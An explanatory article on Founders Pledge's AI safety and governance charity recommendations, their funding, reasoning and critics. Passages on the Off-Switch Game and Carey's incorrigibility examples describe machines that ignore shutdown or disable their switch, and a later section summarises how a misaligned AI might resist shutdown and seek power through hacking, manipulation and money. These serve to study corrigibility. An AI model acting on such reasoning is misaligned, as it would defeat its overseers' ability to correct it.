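# Founders Pledge's recommendations of AI safety and AI governance charities

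## What Founders Pledge is and how it came to recommend AI charities

Founders Pledge is a London charity that asks entrepreneurs to pledge part of the money they make from their companies to charity, and advises them on where to give it. It dates its launch to June 2015 and had 1,000 members by September 2018. Since 2019 its researchers have recommended a small number of organisations that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, alongside charities in climate, global health and other fields. Some do technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

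### The pledge and the money

Members pledge to give away a share of money they may not yet have. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker that has funded Founders Pledge (and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), at first described the pledge as a chosen percentage of "proceeds upon exit". An exit is the sale or stock market listing of a company. By December 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* used the broader phrase "future or current liquidity", which includes founders who already have cash. Many start-ups never reach an exit, so the total given can be much smaller than the total pledged. The most recent figures, in Founders Pledge's *Support our mission*, are more than 2,300 members, $13.6 billion pledged and $1.9 billion "deployed". Members pay no fee, and donations cover the running costs.

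The simplest way to fulfil a pledge is to give directly to a charity. A member can instead pay into a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account that a charity holds in the donor's name. The donor permanently gives up the money when paying it in, and normally gets the tax relief then. The charity owns the assets, and the donor advises it on which organisations to fund and when, which may be years later. Founders Pledge runs DAFs itself, and in 2024 it began accepting private company shares into its US accounts, which helps people whose wealth is in a business they cannot yet sell.

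In a pooled fund, many donors, including people who have taken no pledge, combine their money and let the fund's managers choose the grants. Founders Pledge's *Our unique ingredients*, part of a ten-year review, reports $72.6 million in contributions to the organization's pooled funds and $41.3 million in grants from them. One of these funds, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, covers AI.

Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024 states that its community guided more than $238 million to the charitable sector that year, including more than $143 million to recommended opportunities. Over $85 million of the money for recommended opportunities came through Philanthropy Partnerships, a programme for a small group of very rich donors, so the typical member accounts for less of it than the total suggests. The $143 million counts money granted, and the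 report states no deduction for gifts that donors would have made anyway, although the trustees give *additional* money as the charity's main aim.

The support page lists $193 million going to recommendations in 2025, while Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* lists $196 million. The all-time total was about $493 million in March 2026, more than two thirds of it from 2024 and 2025. That is under 30 per cent of the $1.7 billion that members had moved to the charitable sector by then. The rest did not all go to other charities, because the $1.7 billion seems to include money still waiting in DAFs. In 2025 the amount "moved to the charitable sector" was $359 million, the same as contributions, while grants were $297 million. None of these totals separates AI from climate or health.

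### Recommendations, grants, listings and pass-through money

An organisation's name can appear beside Founders Pledge's for several reasons, only some of which indicate what Founders Pledge's researchers think.

A recommendation is a published judgement by the research team. Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* describes how researchers look for the best solutions to a problem, assess the organisations and people carrying them out, and recommend those that meet the criteria for effectiveness and "pass our impact benchmarks". Founders Pledge calls the result a high-impact funding opportunity. Recommendations are not permanent. For example, Founders Pledge has re-evaluated the forecasting research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of its early choices. The trustees counted 96 live recommendations in 2024, compared with 179 charities and projects identified over the decade.

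A grant is money actually paid to an organisation. At Founders Pledge, a separate Philanthropic Services team does due diligence on the recipient, checks that the payment fits the charity's legal purposes and sends it to the trustees or their delegates for approval. The team doesn't assess whether the recipient is among the best places to give, and a DAF holder can support an organisation that no researcher has studied. On the 2025 figures, roughly a third of the money granted went to organisations outside the recommended list.

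Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* is a public database of organisations that have received money since 2016. Founders Pledge describes them as "vetted and funded" and warns that the list does not cover every grant. The entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, has one sentence about its work and its director, Stuart Russell. It does not show how much the centre received or whether Founders Pledge still recommends it.

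Finally, money can pass through Founders Pledge on its way from another funder to another charity. Some grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have taken this route. SFF organises panels of assessors who recommend grants to donors, chiefly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Its grant list shows both the organisation that a grant is meant to help and the "receiving charity" that takes the payment. In 2024 "Founders Pledge, Inc.", the American arm of the group, appears as the receiving charity for $1,083,000. The stated purpose is general support of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation concerned with extreme risks, so the money was neither a gift to Founders Pledge nor a sum for its researchers to allocate. The purpose is the same in the other rounds below.

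| SFF round | Amount listed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $60,000 from Tallinn | Founders Pledge |
| 2024 | $1,083,000 from Tallinn | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| 2025 | $527,000 from Tallinn, plus $38,000 flagged separately | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| 2026 | $429,000 from Tallinn, plus $650,000 flagged separately, and $3,000 from Dustin Moskovitz | Founders Pledge, Ltd. |

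That comes to about $2.9 million, excluding the flagged sums. In 2021 and 2022, SFF had routed money for the same organisation, then listed as Alpenglow Group Limited, through the Centre for Effective Altruism. SFF thus changed the intermediary while funding the same organisation, as one would expect if Founders Pledge's role was administrative.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists "Founders Pledge, Inc." beside $180,000 and $370,000. These sums were only suggestions, though they could also be mistaken for payments. SFF had simulated what its assessors would recommend if the budget were $5 million or $10 million larger, and published the results for other donors to use.

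The case is confusing because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also has the other two kinds of connection. Founders Pledge lists it in its grantee database and, according to a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, recommended it in August 2023. The recommendation is evidence of what Founders Pledge's researchers concluded, while the SFF money is evidence of what SFF's assessors and donors concluded. Tallinn is also listed among the supporters of Founders Pledge's own running costs, but SFF still chose the grantee.

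### The argument of the 2019 report

The reasoning behind the first AI recommendations comes from *Safeguarding the future* (Halstead, 2019), a survey of catastrophic risks that John Halstead wrote for Founders Pledge. The survey addresses "members who value future generations", and its argument depends on that value, so a member who cares mainly about people alive today would need a different argument.

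It starts with the size of the future. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years and civilisation could last for millions, so most of whatever a person values, such as happiness, knowledge or creativity, lies ahead. Founders Pledge's companion article, *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future*, suggests that as many as 10^32 people could live in the future if humanity spreads beyond Earth. That is around ten billion trillion times the present population, not "trillions of trillions" as the article says. Longtermism is roughly the view that an action's total impact depends largely on its effect on the very distant future. If the number of future people is anywhere near that large, even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs most other things a donor could buy.

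Halstead next argues that the danger is mostly man-made. He infers from humanity's long survival that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards pose a relatively small risk. To illustrate, if nature had carried a 1 in 100 chance of extinction every century, the odds of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. A sceptic can reply that only survivors are around to make this calculation, which weakens the inference somewhat. New technologies have no such track record. The capacity to wage war rose sharply along with living standards after the Industrial Revolution, and nuclear weapons gave humanity, perhaps for the first time, the means to destroy itself. Halstead thought that biotechnology and AI could pose even more serious risks.

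Halstead argued that governments will do too little about existential risk. Future people would gain most from prevention, but they cannot vote or pay for it. The benefits also spread across the world, so no single country captures them all. Politicians tend to neglect the risks because they are unprecedented and fairly unlikely in any given year, and people react in much the same way to a million deaths as to a hundred million. Halstead concluded that donors could still find "low-hanging fruit", and compared them to venture capitalists entering a large, uncrowded market. The summary gives no spending figures to support this. The companion article gives one comparison, from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the world spends more each year on ice cream than on reducing existential risk. Low spending shows that there is room for more, but not that good organisations exist to use the money.

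Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* (2019), the short version of the report, puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at "plausibly greater than 1 in 100", based on the evidence and expert surveys. A footnote adds that Ord puts the risk at about 1 in 12, but his published figure is 1 in 6, and it refers to existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The summary wrongly treats this as the same as "global catastrophic risk". A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people and left civilisation able to recover would be appalling, but it would not rule out the million-year future on which the argument depends.

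Published estimates of the risk run from about 1 per cent to nearly 20 per cent and tend to come from people already worried about the subject, so an obvious objection is that they are too uncertain to direct anyone's money. Halstead conceded that estimation is difficult but argued that a donor does not need a precise figure. If the risk is plausibly above 1 in 100, the stakes are high enough to justify a serious effort to reduce it. Halstead applied the same reasoning to nuclear winter. Experts disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would block out the sun for years, and Halstead thought it "premature to rule it out".

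This is a fair reply to someone who wants certainty before caring at all, since people routinely insure against risks of 1 in 100. It helps much less in choosing between charities, because the value of a gift depends on how far it lowers the risk. The summary doesn't estimate whether a million dollars buys a reduction of one in a million or one in a trillion. Founders Pledge later tried to make such comparisons more systematic. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a method borrowed from chess, in which its researchers compare opportunities two at a time and convert their judgements into scores. The scores make the judgements easier to compare, but they will be wrong if the judgements are wrong.

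### From the risk to a list of five

Halstead ranked AI and biotechnology as the greatest threats, ahead of nuclear war and climate change. Halstead argued that humans dominate the planet because of a fairly small advantage in intelligence over chimpanzees, and that most AI researchers surveyed expected machines to reach human-level intelligence within a hundred years. Nobody knew how to make sure that such machines would share human interests. Narrow systems already did what their designers specified instead of what the designers wanted, behaved unreliably in new settings and were hard to oversee. These failures were usually trivial, but might not be in a highly capable general system. Halstead also raised the risk of misuse, since a single state with such a system could become unassailably powerful.

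The summary offers donors three ways to help:

- **Field-building:** increase the number of AI researchers who take safety seriously, so that a culture of safety exists as the technology develops over the coming decades.
- **Technical research:** work in computer science on making AI safe, which Halstead thought could matter especially if advanced AI came sooner than expected.
- **Governance:** study the coordination problems that powerful AI would create, and raise awareness of them among national governments and international bodies.

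How much weight each deserves depends heavily on timing. Field-building takes years to produce results, and Halstead wrote with a timescale of decades in mind. By 2024, Founders Pledge's researchers expected highly capable general AI systems within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years.

Founders Pledge then made five recommendations, drawing on background research by Open Philanthropy. Two concerned AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI did technical and advocacy work and trained future researchers, which covered the first two routes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, analysed policy on new technologies and national security, which covered the third. Two more recommendations, the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University and the biosecurity programmes of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dealt with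 biological threats. The fifth was Tetlock's research at the University of Pennsylvania on forecasting global catastrophic risks.

This list is harder to date. A notice on the summary page gives its last update as 2019, but the page cites Ord's *The Precipice*, published in 2020. The EA Forum wiki entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates Halstead's report to January 2019, with an update in December 2020. The entry also dates the Georgetown centre's start to January 2019 and cites press coverage of it from 28 February. A report finished in January could hardly have recommended the centre, so it was probably added later, and the list of five probably reflects the revised report.

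The wiki also lists four recommended organisations, while Founders Pledge lists five. An event run with Founders Pledge may explain the difference. *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity*, by Founders Pledge, describes how a member, Erik Bergman, gave $100,000 and let the audience at a technology conference in London divide it by vote among four recommended opportunities, which did not include the Center for Health Security. The Berkeley centre received the largest share, $43,280, and the Georgetown centre received $17,910. The wiki's editors may have used a similar shorter list, or an earlier edition of the report. The companion article lists all five organisations. It must date from 2020 or 2021, because it cites Ord's book and describes a fund that opened in December 2021 as still planned.

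## The first recommendations, 2019 to 2020: Berkeley's AI safety centre and Georgetown's technology policy centre

Founders Pledge was recommending the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) by 12 June 2019, when CHAI (2019) reported the recommendation on its website. It probably began recommending the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2020. The reasons Founders Pledge published for the two recommendations refer to events of 2020, so they give its case at the end of this first round.

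### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI opened in 2016. Russell, its director, co-wrote an AI textbook used at over 1,500 universities. CHAI's researchers doubt an assumption behind most AI research, that designers can state a machine's objective completely and correctly. They propose machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

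Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* bases the case for the centre on its research, field-building and public influence. As evidence of the centre's research, Founders Pledge cited dozens of papers since 2016, three of them accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Field-building is the part of the case for CHAI with the most figures. CHAI usually hosted about seven interns a year and was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in 2020–21. Its alumni had gone to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Its annual workshop drew 85 people in May 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it moved online. The in-person event cost about $85,000, or $1,000 per attendee.

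As evidence of public influence, Founders Pledge cited Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a TED talk, invitations to advise governments, and observer status at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that then had 15 members. It also cited *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell co-wrote and that had more than 70 million views. The film is a campaign piece against autonomous weapons, so its audience is weak evidence of progress on Founders Pledge's concern, losing control of very capable systems.

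These figures show that the centre was busy and well connected, but not how many of the students would have worked on AI safety anyway. Founders Pledge also gave no estimate of what a further donation would achieve. Its argument about reputation is harder to quantify but more persuasive. AI safety was controversial, and Founders Pledge thought researchers of Russell's standing could make it academically respectable.

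### The claim that CHAI had proved deference

Founders Pledge credited CHAI with introducing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and with proving that the method produces beneficial machines that are "necessarily deferential to humans". It described this as potentially one of the centre's most significant results. The paper it refers to, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, defines the method and proves several results about it, but does not prove that the machines will defer to humans.

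In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone's actions, assumes they are close to optimal, and infers what the person is trying to achieve. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes this a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

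Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the human makes two staples, a robot that reads this as a preference for staples will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the human loses 0.02 at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

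Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert's normal behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot. They also prove that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a simpler planning problem for a single agent, and that a robot left to act alone should maximise reward for its average estimate of θ. None of the theorems involves an off switch.

The same four researchers, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, proved the deference theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which.

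| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm (0.4 × 10 = 4). The theorem shows more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot trying to benefit the human never loses by deferring, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot defers because the human's decision is useful information, so it needs no built-in obedience.

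The result depends on several conditions, including the robot's uncertainty about the action's value. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from asking.

The robot also gains from deferring only if the human is competent enough. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. That threshold equals the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. By the same arithmetic, a robot that is 95 per cent confident the action is good would defer only to a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which worse mistakes are rarer, and find a similar trade-off. They say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

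The model also assumes that waiting has no drawbacks and that the human is the only source of information about the objective. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might do better to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them.

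Finally, the robot's uncertainty has to cover the mistakes that its designers actually made. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games to show what happens when it does not. (An incorrigible system resists correction or shutdown.) In the basic game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed the sign, making the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ will change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever the human does.

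If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can get an expected 0.9. That fix fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on a small, verified piece of code and keep working when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named mistaken models as a subject for future work. Carey even thought it feasible to describe a suitable system within the CIRL framework. But an off switch matters most when designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold in that case. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), co-written by CHAI's Andrew Critch,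 accepts this point. "Necessarily deferential" was therefore wrong. It would be fair to say that CHAI's researchers had found conditions under which a machine has a reason to accept correction, which is still a substantial contribution for a young centre.

Researchers are still working on those conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a machine will defer to a fully rational human, but must be uncertain to defer to a less rational one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) seeks a guarantee from a small set of specially designed utility functions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a limit on learning by observation. If the same action is best under two goals, seeing the human take it can never make the robot certain which goal the human has. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes the CIRL deference result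 as fragile, citing Carey.

CHAI's position in 2026 is less clear than that of its ideas. Founders Pledge still has CHAI on its list of five from 2019 to 2020, with a notice that some details may be out of date. The EA Forum wiki's total for CHAI's funding only runs to June 2022. Neither source shows whether CHAI needs money now.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET analysed policy and aimed to train people for work in government. Because it had little track record, Founders Pledge mainly cited its organisational strength in recommending it, especially the abilities of its founding director, Jason Matheny. Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and founded New Harvest, a research institute for growing animal products from cells.

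CSET gave Founders Pledge two case studies of its influence, only one of which could be published. The published case concerned the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense released in early 2020. CSET researchers took part in workshops while the department was drafting the principles, and the supporting documents list two CSET members as consultants. The first principle calls for responsible use of AI, and the fourth stresses reliability, safety and security.

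This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that CSET changed the text, or that the text changed what the department did. Founders Pledge acknowledged that it had found no in-depth analysis of the principles' value or of CSET's role, and it took the consultants' names only as "some evidence" of reputation and influence. It also listed as open questions whether so new an organisation could achieve impact at scale and how much of CSET's funding gap other donors would fill over the next year.

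Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the grant that launched CSET in January 2019, lists more concerns than Founders Pledge does. One was that the risks might be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice yet. Another was that CSET might draw attention to AI and security and so prompt premature regulation that did harm. Founders Pledge left out this second concern, the only one in which a donation makes things worse. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

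Matheny did leave, for a White House post in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET over three years, so it evidently thought the centre could do without its founder. By July 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and the EA Forum wiki called it the largest AI policy research centre in the United States. Because the grant was for three years, these figures are a poor guide to the centre's finances in 2026. Like CHAI, CSET remains on Founders Pledge's old list.

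### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Founders Pledge did not include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in its five recommendations of 2019 to 2020, or among the four organisations in its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, from 2024. No primary source cited here shows that Founders Pledge has ever recommended or funded GovAI. GovAI began in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and left the University of Oxford in 2021.

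Before it became fully independent in 2024, GovAI stated that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy and named four other main institutional funders, none of which was Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge is also missing from the donors thanked in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2024 list includes anonymous donors and is explicitly incomplete, so a small grant or a gift from an individual member remains possible. The only documented connection is that GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, spoke at Founders Pledge's members' retreat in 2024. Founders Pledge has not explained why it has not recommended GovAI, and the lack of a recommendation does not mean that it judged GovAI unfavourably.

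GovAI has grown quickly. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and reports spending $11.9 million that year, almost double the 2024 figure. Its three-month fellowships attracted 18,000 applications. For 2026 it planned to enlarge its research team by 25 to 50 per cent and host about 100 fellows. Open Philanthropy remained a major supporter; Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a grant of $2.8 million.

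### Relying on Open Philanthropy

The first reason Founders Pledge gave for recommending each of CHAI and CSET was that Open Philanthropy recommended it. Founders Pledge named Daniel Dewey as "the expert we defer to in this area" on CHAI's contribution to technical research. It took Dewey's view from suggestions that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote for individual donors in 2017, when CHAI was about a year old.

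Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of both centres, and it was paying for part of Founders Pledge's work. Its grants database gives these amounts:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,032,947 | General support over two years |
| February 2018 | $5,222,653 | General support over three years |
| December 2020 | $1,500,000 | General support |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | General support |
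| 2023 | $2,250,000 | General support |
| Undated | $250,000 | Multiplier Initiative |

Open Philanthropy's grants to Founders Pledge total about $11.3 million, of which $7.8 million came by the end of 2020. Both recommendation pages disclose that Open Philanthropy "has made several unrelated grants to Founders Pledge", but they omit the amounts. "Unrelated" is a reasonable description of the grants' stated purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* describes the aim as freeing staff from fundraising so that they could secure pledges and advise donors. Even so, an adviser that receives this much support from one funder has a reason not to contradict that funder.

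There is a good case for the arrangement. Open Philanthropy had specialists whom a small research team could not match. Before funding CSET, it checked Matheny's reputation with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It published its doubts and spent its own money on the basis of its conclusions. It also had no obvious way to profit from entrepreneurs giving to the same organisations. Repeating its work might not have been worth the effort.

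Founders Pledge, Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can all supported CHAI, but their judgements were much less independent than a donor could easily assume. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective giving, used to recommend CHAI because Founders Pledge had carried out "an evaluation highlighting its cost-effectiveness", and it cited Open Philanthropy's funding as a further sign. But Founders Pledge had published no cost-effectiveness estimate, and its evaluation drew on Open Philanthropy's research.

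Giving What We Can later dropped CHAI from its recommendations because it decided to rely only on evaluators it had examined in 2023, and it had not yet examined Founders Pledge. It found no fault with CHAI and continued to accept donations for it. According to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*, it has since looked into Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, but that provides little evidence about the quality of the AI research.

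Founders Pledge itself now takes a different line. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* calls independence from the largest funders "a strategic asset".

### Room for more funding

CSET started with $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August, for a total of $101.9 million. CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki. It had also received almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 95 per cent of the money CHAI received from these three funders.

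An ordinary member's gift is very small compared with these sums. The $17,910 that CSET received from the audience vote in London would have covered about 14 hours of its starting budget of $11 million a year. A large gift, however, may lead the main funder to give less. For example, if Open Philanthropy cut its next grant by 80 cents for every outside dollar, CSET would gain only 20 cents from each of those dollars.

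Open Philanthropy could spend the other 80 cents on something else, perhaps in the same field, so the donor would in effect be adding to Open Philanthropy's budget. Small donors also give an organisation some protection if its main funder changes its mind. And a well-funded organisation can still have good uses for more money. Founders Pledge mentioned, for example, that CHAI might open branches at other leading universities.

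These are reasons to think that a gift would do some good. To justify calling CHAI "one of the best donation opportunities available", Founders Pledge needed to show that CHAI could do more with the next dollar than less well-funded groups could, but it gave no figure for CHAI's funding gap. It did at least raise the question of whether CSET needed more funding, which Open Philanthropy soon answered by committing another $46.9 million in 2021.

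## The 2023 and 2024 recommendations: three policy organisations and a technical research group

Founders Pledge produced its own long study for its second round of AI recommendations. It recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in August 2023. In June 2024 it published the study and recommended CLTR again, along with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) and FAR.AI. The 2024 list did not include CHAI or CSET.

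### The 2024 report on advanced AI

Tom Barnes, who wrote the report, joined Founders Pledge as a researcher in 2021 and spent part of 2024 seconded to the UK government as an AI policy expert. He wrote a 140-page technical version and a condensed guide for donors. Founders Pledge still counts its work on advanced AI among its flagship reports.

Barnes (2024) summarises the argument of *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in six claims. Highly capable general AI is likely within a couple of decades and could arrive within a few years. It will bring many risks, some catastrophic. AI companies, funded by big technology firms, are racing to build it without enough caution. Governments lack the resources to restrain them and are vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they should oversee. Philanthropists must therefore step in. They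 should focus particularly on global resilience, government capacity, coordination between the major players, and technical safety research.

The summary does not give enough support for its step from government failure to philanthropy. Donors cannot regulate a company or order it to stop, so the case depends on whether the people they fund succeed in helping governments and companies act better.

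Barnes's main conclusion from the secondment was that governments are not prepared for the dangers of advanced AI. This is first-hand evidence, though from only one government. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the UK had built some of the world's strongest AI safety infrastructure, so most other governments were probably even less prepared.

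Founders Pledge's 2019 report, *Safeguarding the future*, cited surveys in which most AI researchers expected human-level AI within 100 years, whereas Barnes gave a much nearer date as Founders Pledge's own view. Halstead explained government neglect with reasons that apply to any global catastrophe, while Barnes blamed the AI industry. The condensed guide argues that even well-meaning companies will cut corners under competition. Persuading AI researchers to care about safety, the first of the three approaches in the 2019 report, would then be less useful alone.

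The forecast is hard to test because Barnes did not define "advanced AI" precisely. When asked about the term on the EA Forum, Barnes replied that it was mostly intentionally loose and meant much the same as "transformative AI". That term usually refers to AI whose effects rival those of the Industrial Revolution.

The announcement also does not explain how Founders Pledge chose the four organisations, stating only that it had "recently evaluated" them and was evaluating others. The forum version describes the report as the first to outline how donations can reduce AI risks cost-effectively, but none of the four recommendation pages contains a cost-effectiveness estimate or names an organisation that Founders Pledge considered and rejected.

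### Four priorities, four organisations

Founders Pledge wrote that the four organisations covered its "four respective focus areas", but did not say which organisation covered which area. The order of the two lists implies the matches below.

| Priority | Organisation | Evidence of past results | Use of new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global resilience | CLTR | Three named changes in UK policy | Grow from nine staff to fifteen |
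| Government capacity | LawAI | Advice to lawmakers and alumni in influential posts, none named | Operations staff, research, policy advice, training |
| Coordination of major players | EIP | A workshop for AI funders | More staff, more institutions |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI | Published research, tests of GPT-4, international dialogues | More research and events |

Resilience is the loosest match. In the condensed guide, resilience means preparing for the failure of preventive measures, for example with contingency plans for a dangerous AI system and reliable ways to shut it down. A forum reader asked which organisations did this well and got no answer. CLTR works on government preparedness, but none of the policy changes that Founders Pledge credits to it is a contingency plan or a shutdown mechanism for AI. CLTR would fit at least as well under government capacity.

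### Objections to the report's argument

Matthew Barnett, who had read part of the condensed guide and quoted passages from the full report, wrote the most detailed criticism on the EA Forum. Barnes did not reply to him in the thread.

Barnett first disputed the claim that AI companies have an incentive to act irresponsibly. The guide compares them to chemical companies that pollute rivers, because society suffers harms that the companies do not. Barnett replied that an existential catastrophe would kill developers along with everyone else, so fully rational and informed developers might have no reason to race. Barnett saw ignorance as the main danger, since nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades.

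However, even developers who share a risk and understand it perfectly could have an incentive to take it when doing so is terrible for the world. Suppose that skipping a safety test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and that each person would accept that risk for $10,000. A company with 1,000 owners and staff would gain by skipping the test if this saved them more than $10 million, but compensating all eight billion people at the same rate would cost $80 trillion.

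Barnett was right to separate the two problems, because they call for different remedies. A tax or similar regulation could help if companies harm others, while research is more useful if nobody knows what AI will do. The 2024 list includes organisations that work on each problem, so it does not depend heavily on who is right.

The full report also claims that developers must align a powerful AI system "on the first try", since a misaligned system would expect humans to shut it down and would try to stop them. Barnett expected the first general systems to be too weak to overpower humanity, which would leave many chances to learn from failures. AI has become much more capable since Barnett wrote in June 2024. In 2026, Founders Pledge described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as able to breach computer networks autonomously. But several generations of models came in between, as Barnett had predicted.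 People still disagree about whether lessons from systems that people can correct will carry over to a system that can resist correction.

Barnett's last objection concerned how an AI system might seek power. The report lists hacking, manipulating people, gaining social influence, acquiring money and developing new technologies. Barnett pointed out that people with conflicting goals usually get what they want through trade, compromise and the law, and saw no reason to assume that AI systems would behave worse. One reply is that people obey the law partly because no individual is strong enough to defy everyone else, but a very capable AI system might be. Barnett thought legal institutions could grow stronger as AI systems took on roles within them. If so, work on those institutions would become more valuable.

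### CLTR and the argument from British influence

CLTR advises governments, mainly the British one, on extreme risks from AI and biology and on risk management in general. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* begins its case for the charity with the importance of the UK. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had offices in London, and leading research centres on extreme risks were in Oxford and Cambridge. Other countries might also copy British policy because the UK has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a large economy and an alliance with the United States. The prime minister had just announced a global AI safety summit for autumn 2023 and hoped to make the UK the "home of global AI safety regulation".

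This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to the UK, but it overstates the country's power over AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and a London office gives British ministers only limited leverage over what happens there. The hope about regulation has also gone largely unfulfilled. The UK has influenced AI safety more through technical expertise than through law. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. The EU's AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced models in August 2026.

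Founders Pledge credits CLTR with contributing to three policy changes:

- **Defence:** the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy mentions AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes safety measures.
- **Biosecurity:** the government's revised Biological Security Strategy of 2023 drew on CLTR's expertise and contacts.
- **Risk assessment:** the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's review of major threats, now looks five years ahead instead of two, and a new exercise covers longer-term risks.

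CLTR had also given oral evidence to a parliamentary committee and helped the Institute for Government, a think tank, with a report on managing extreme risks. Founders Pledge gives a more concrete record for CLTR than for LawAI or EIP, although only the defence example is specifically about AI.

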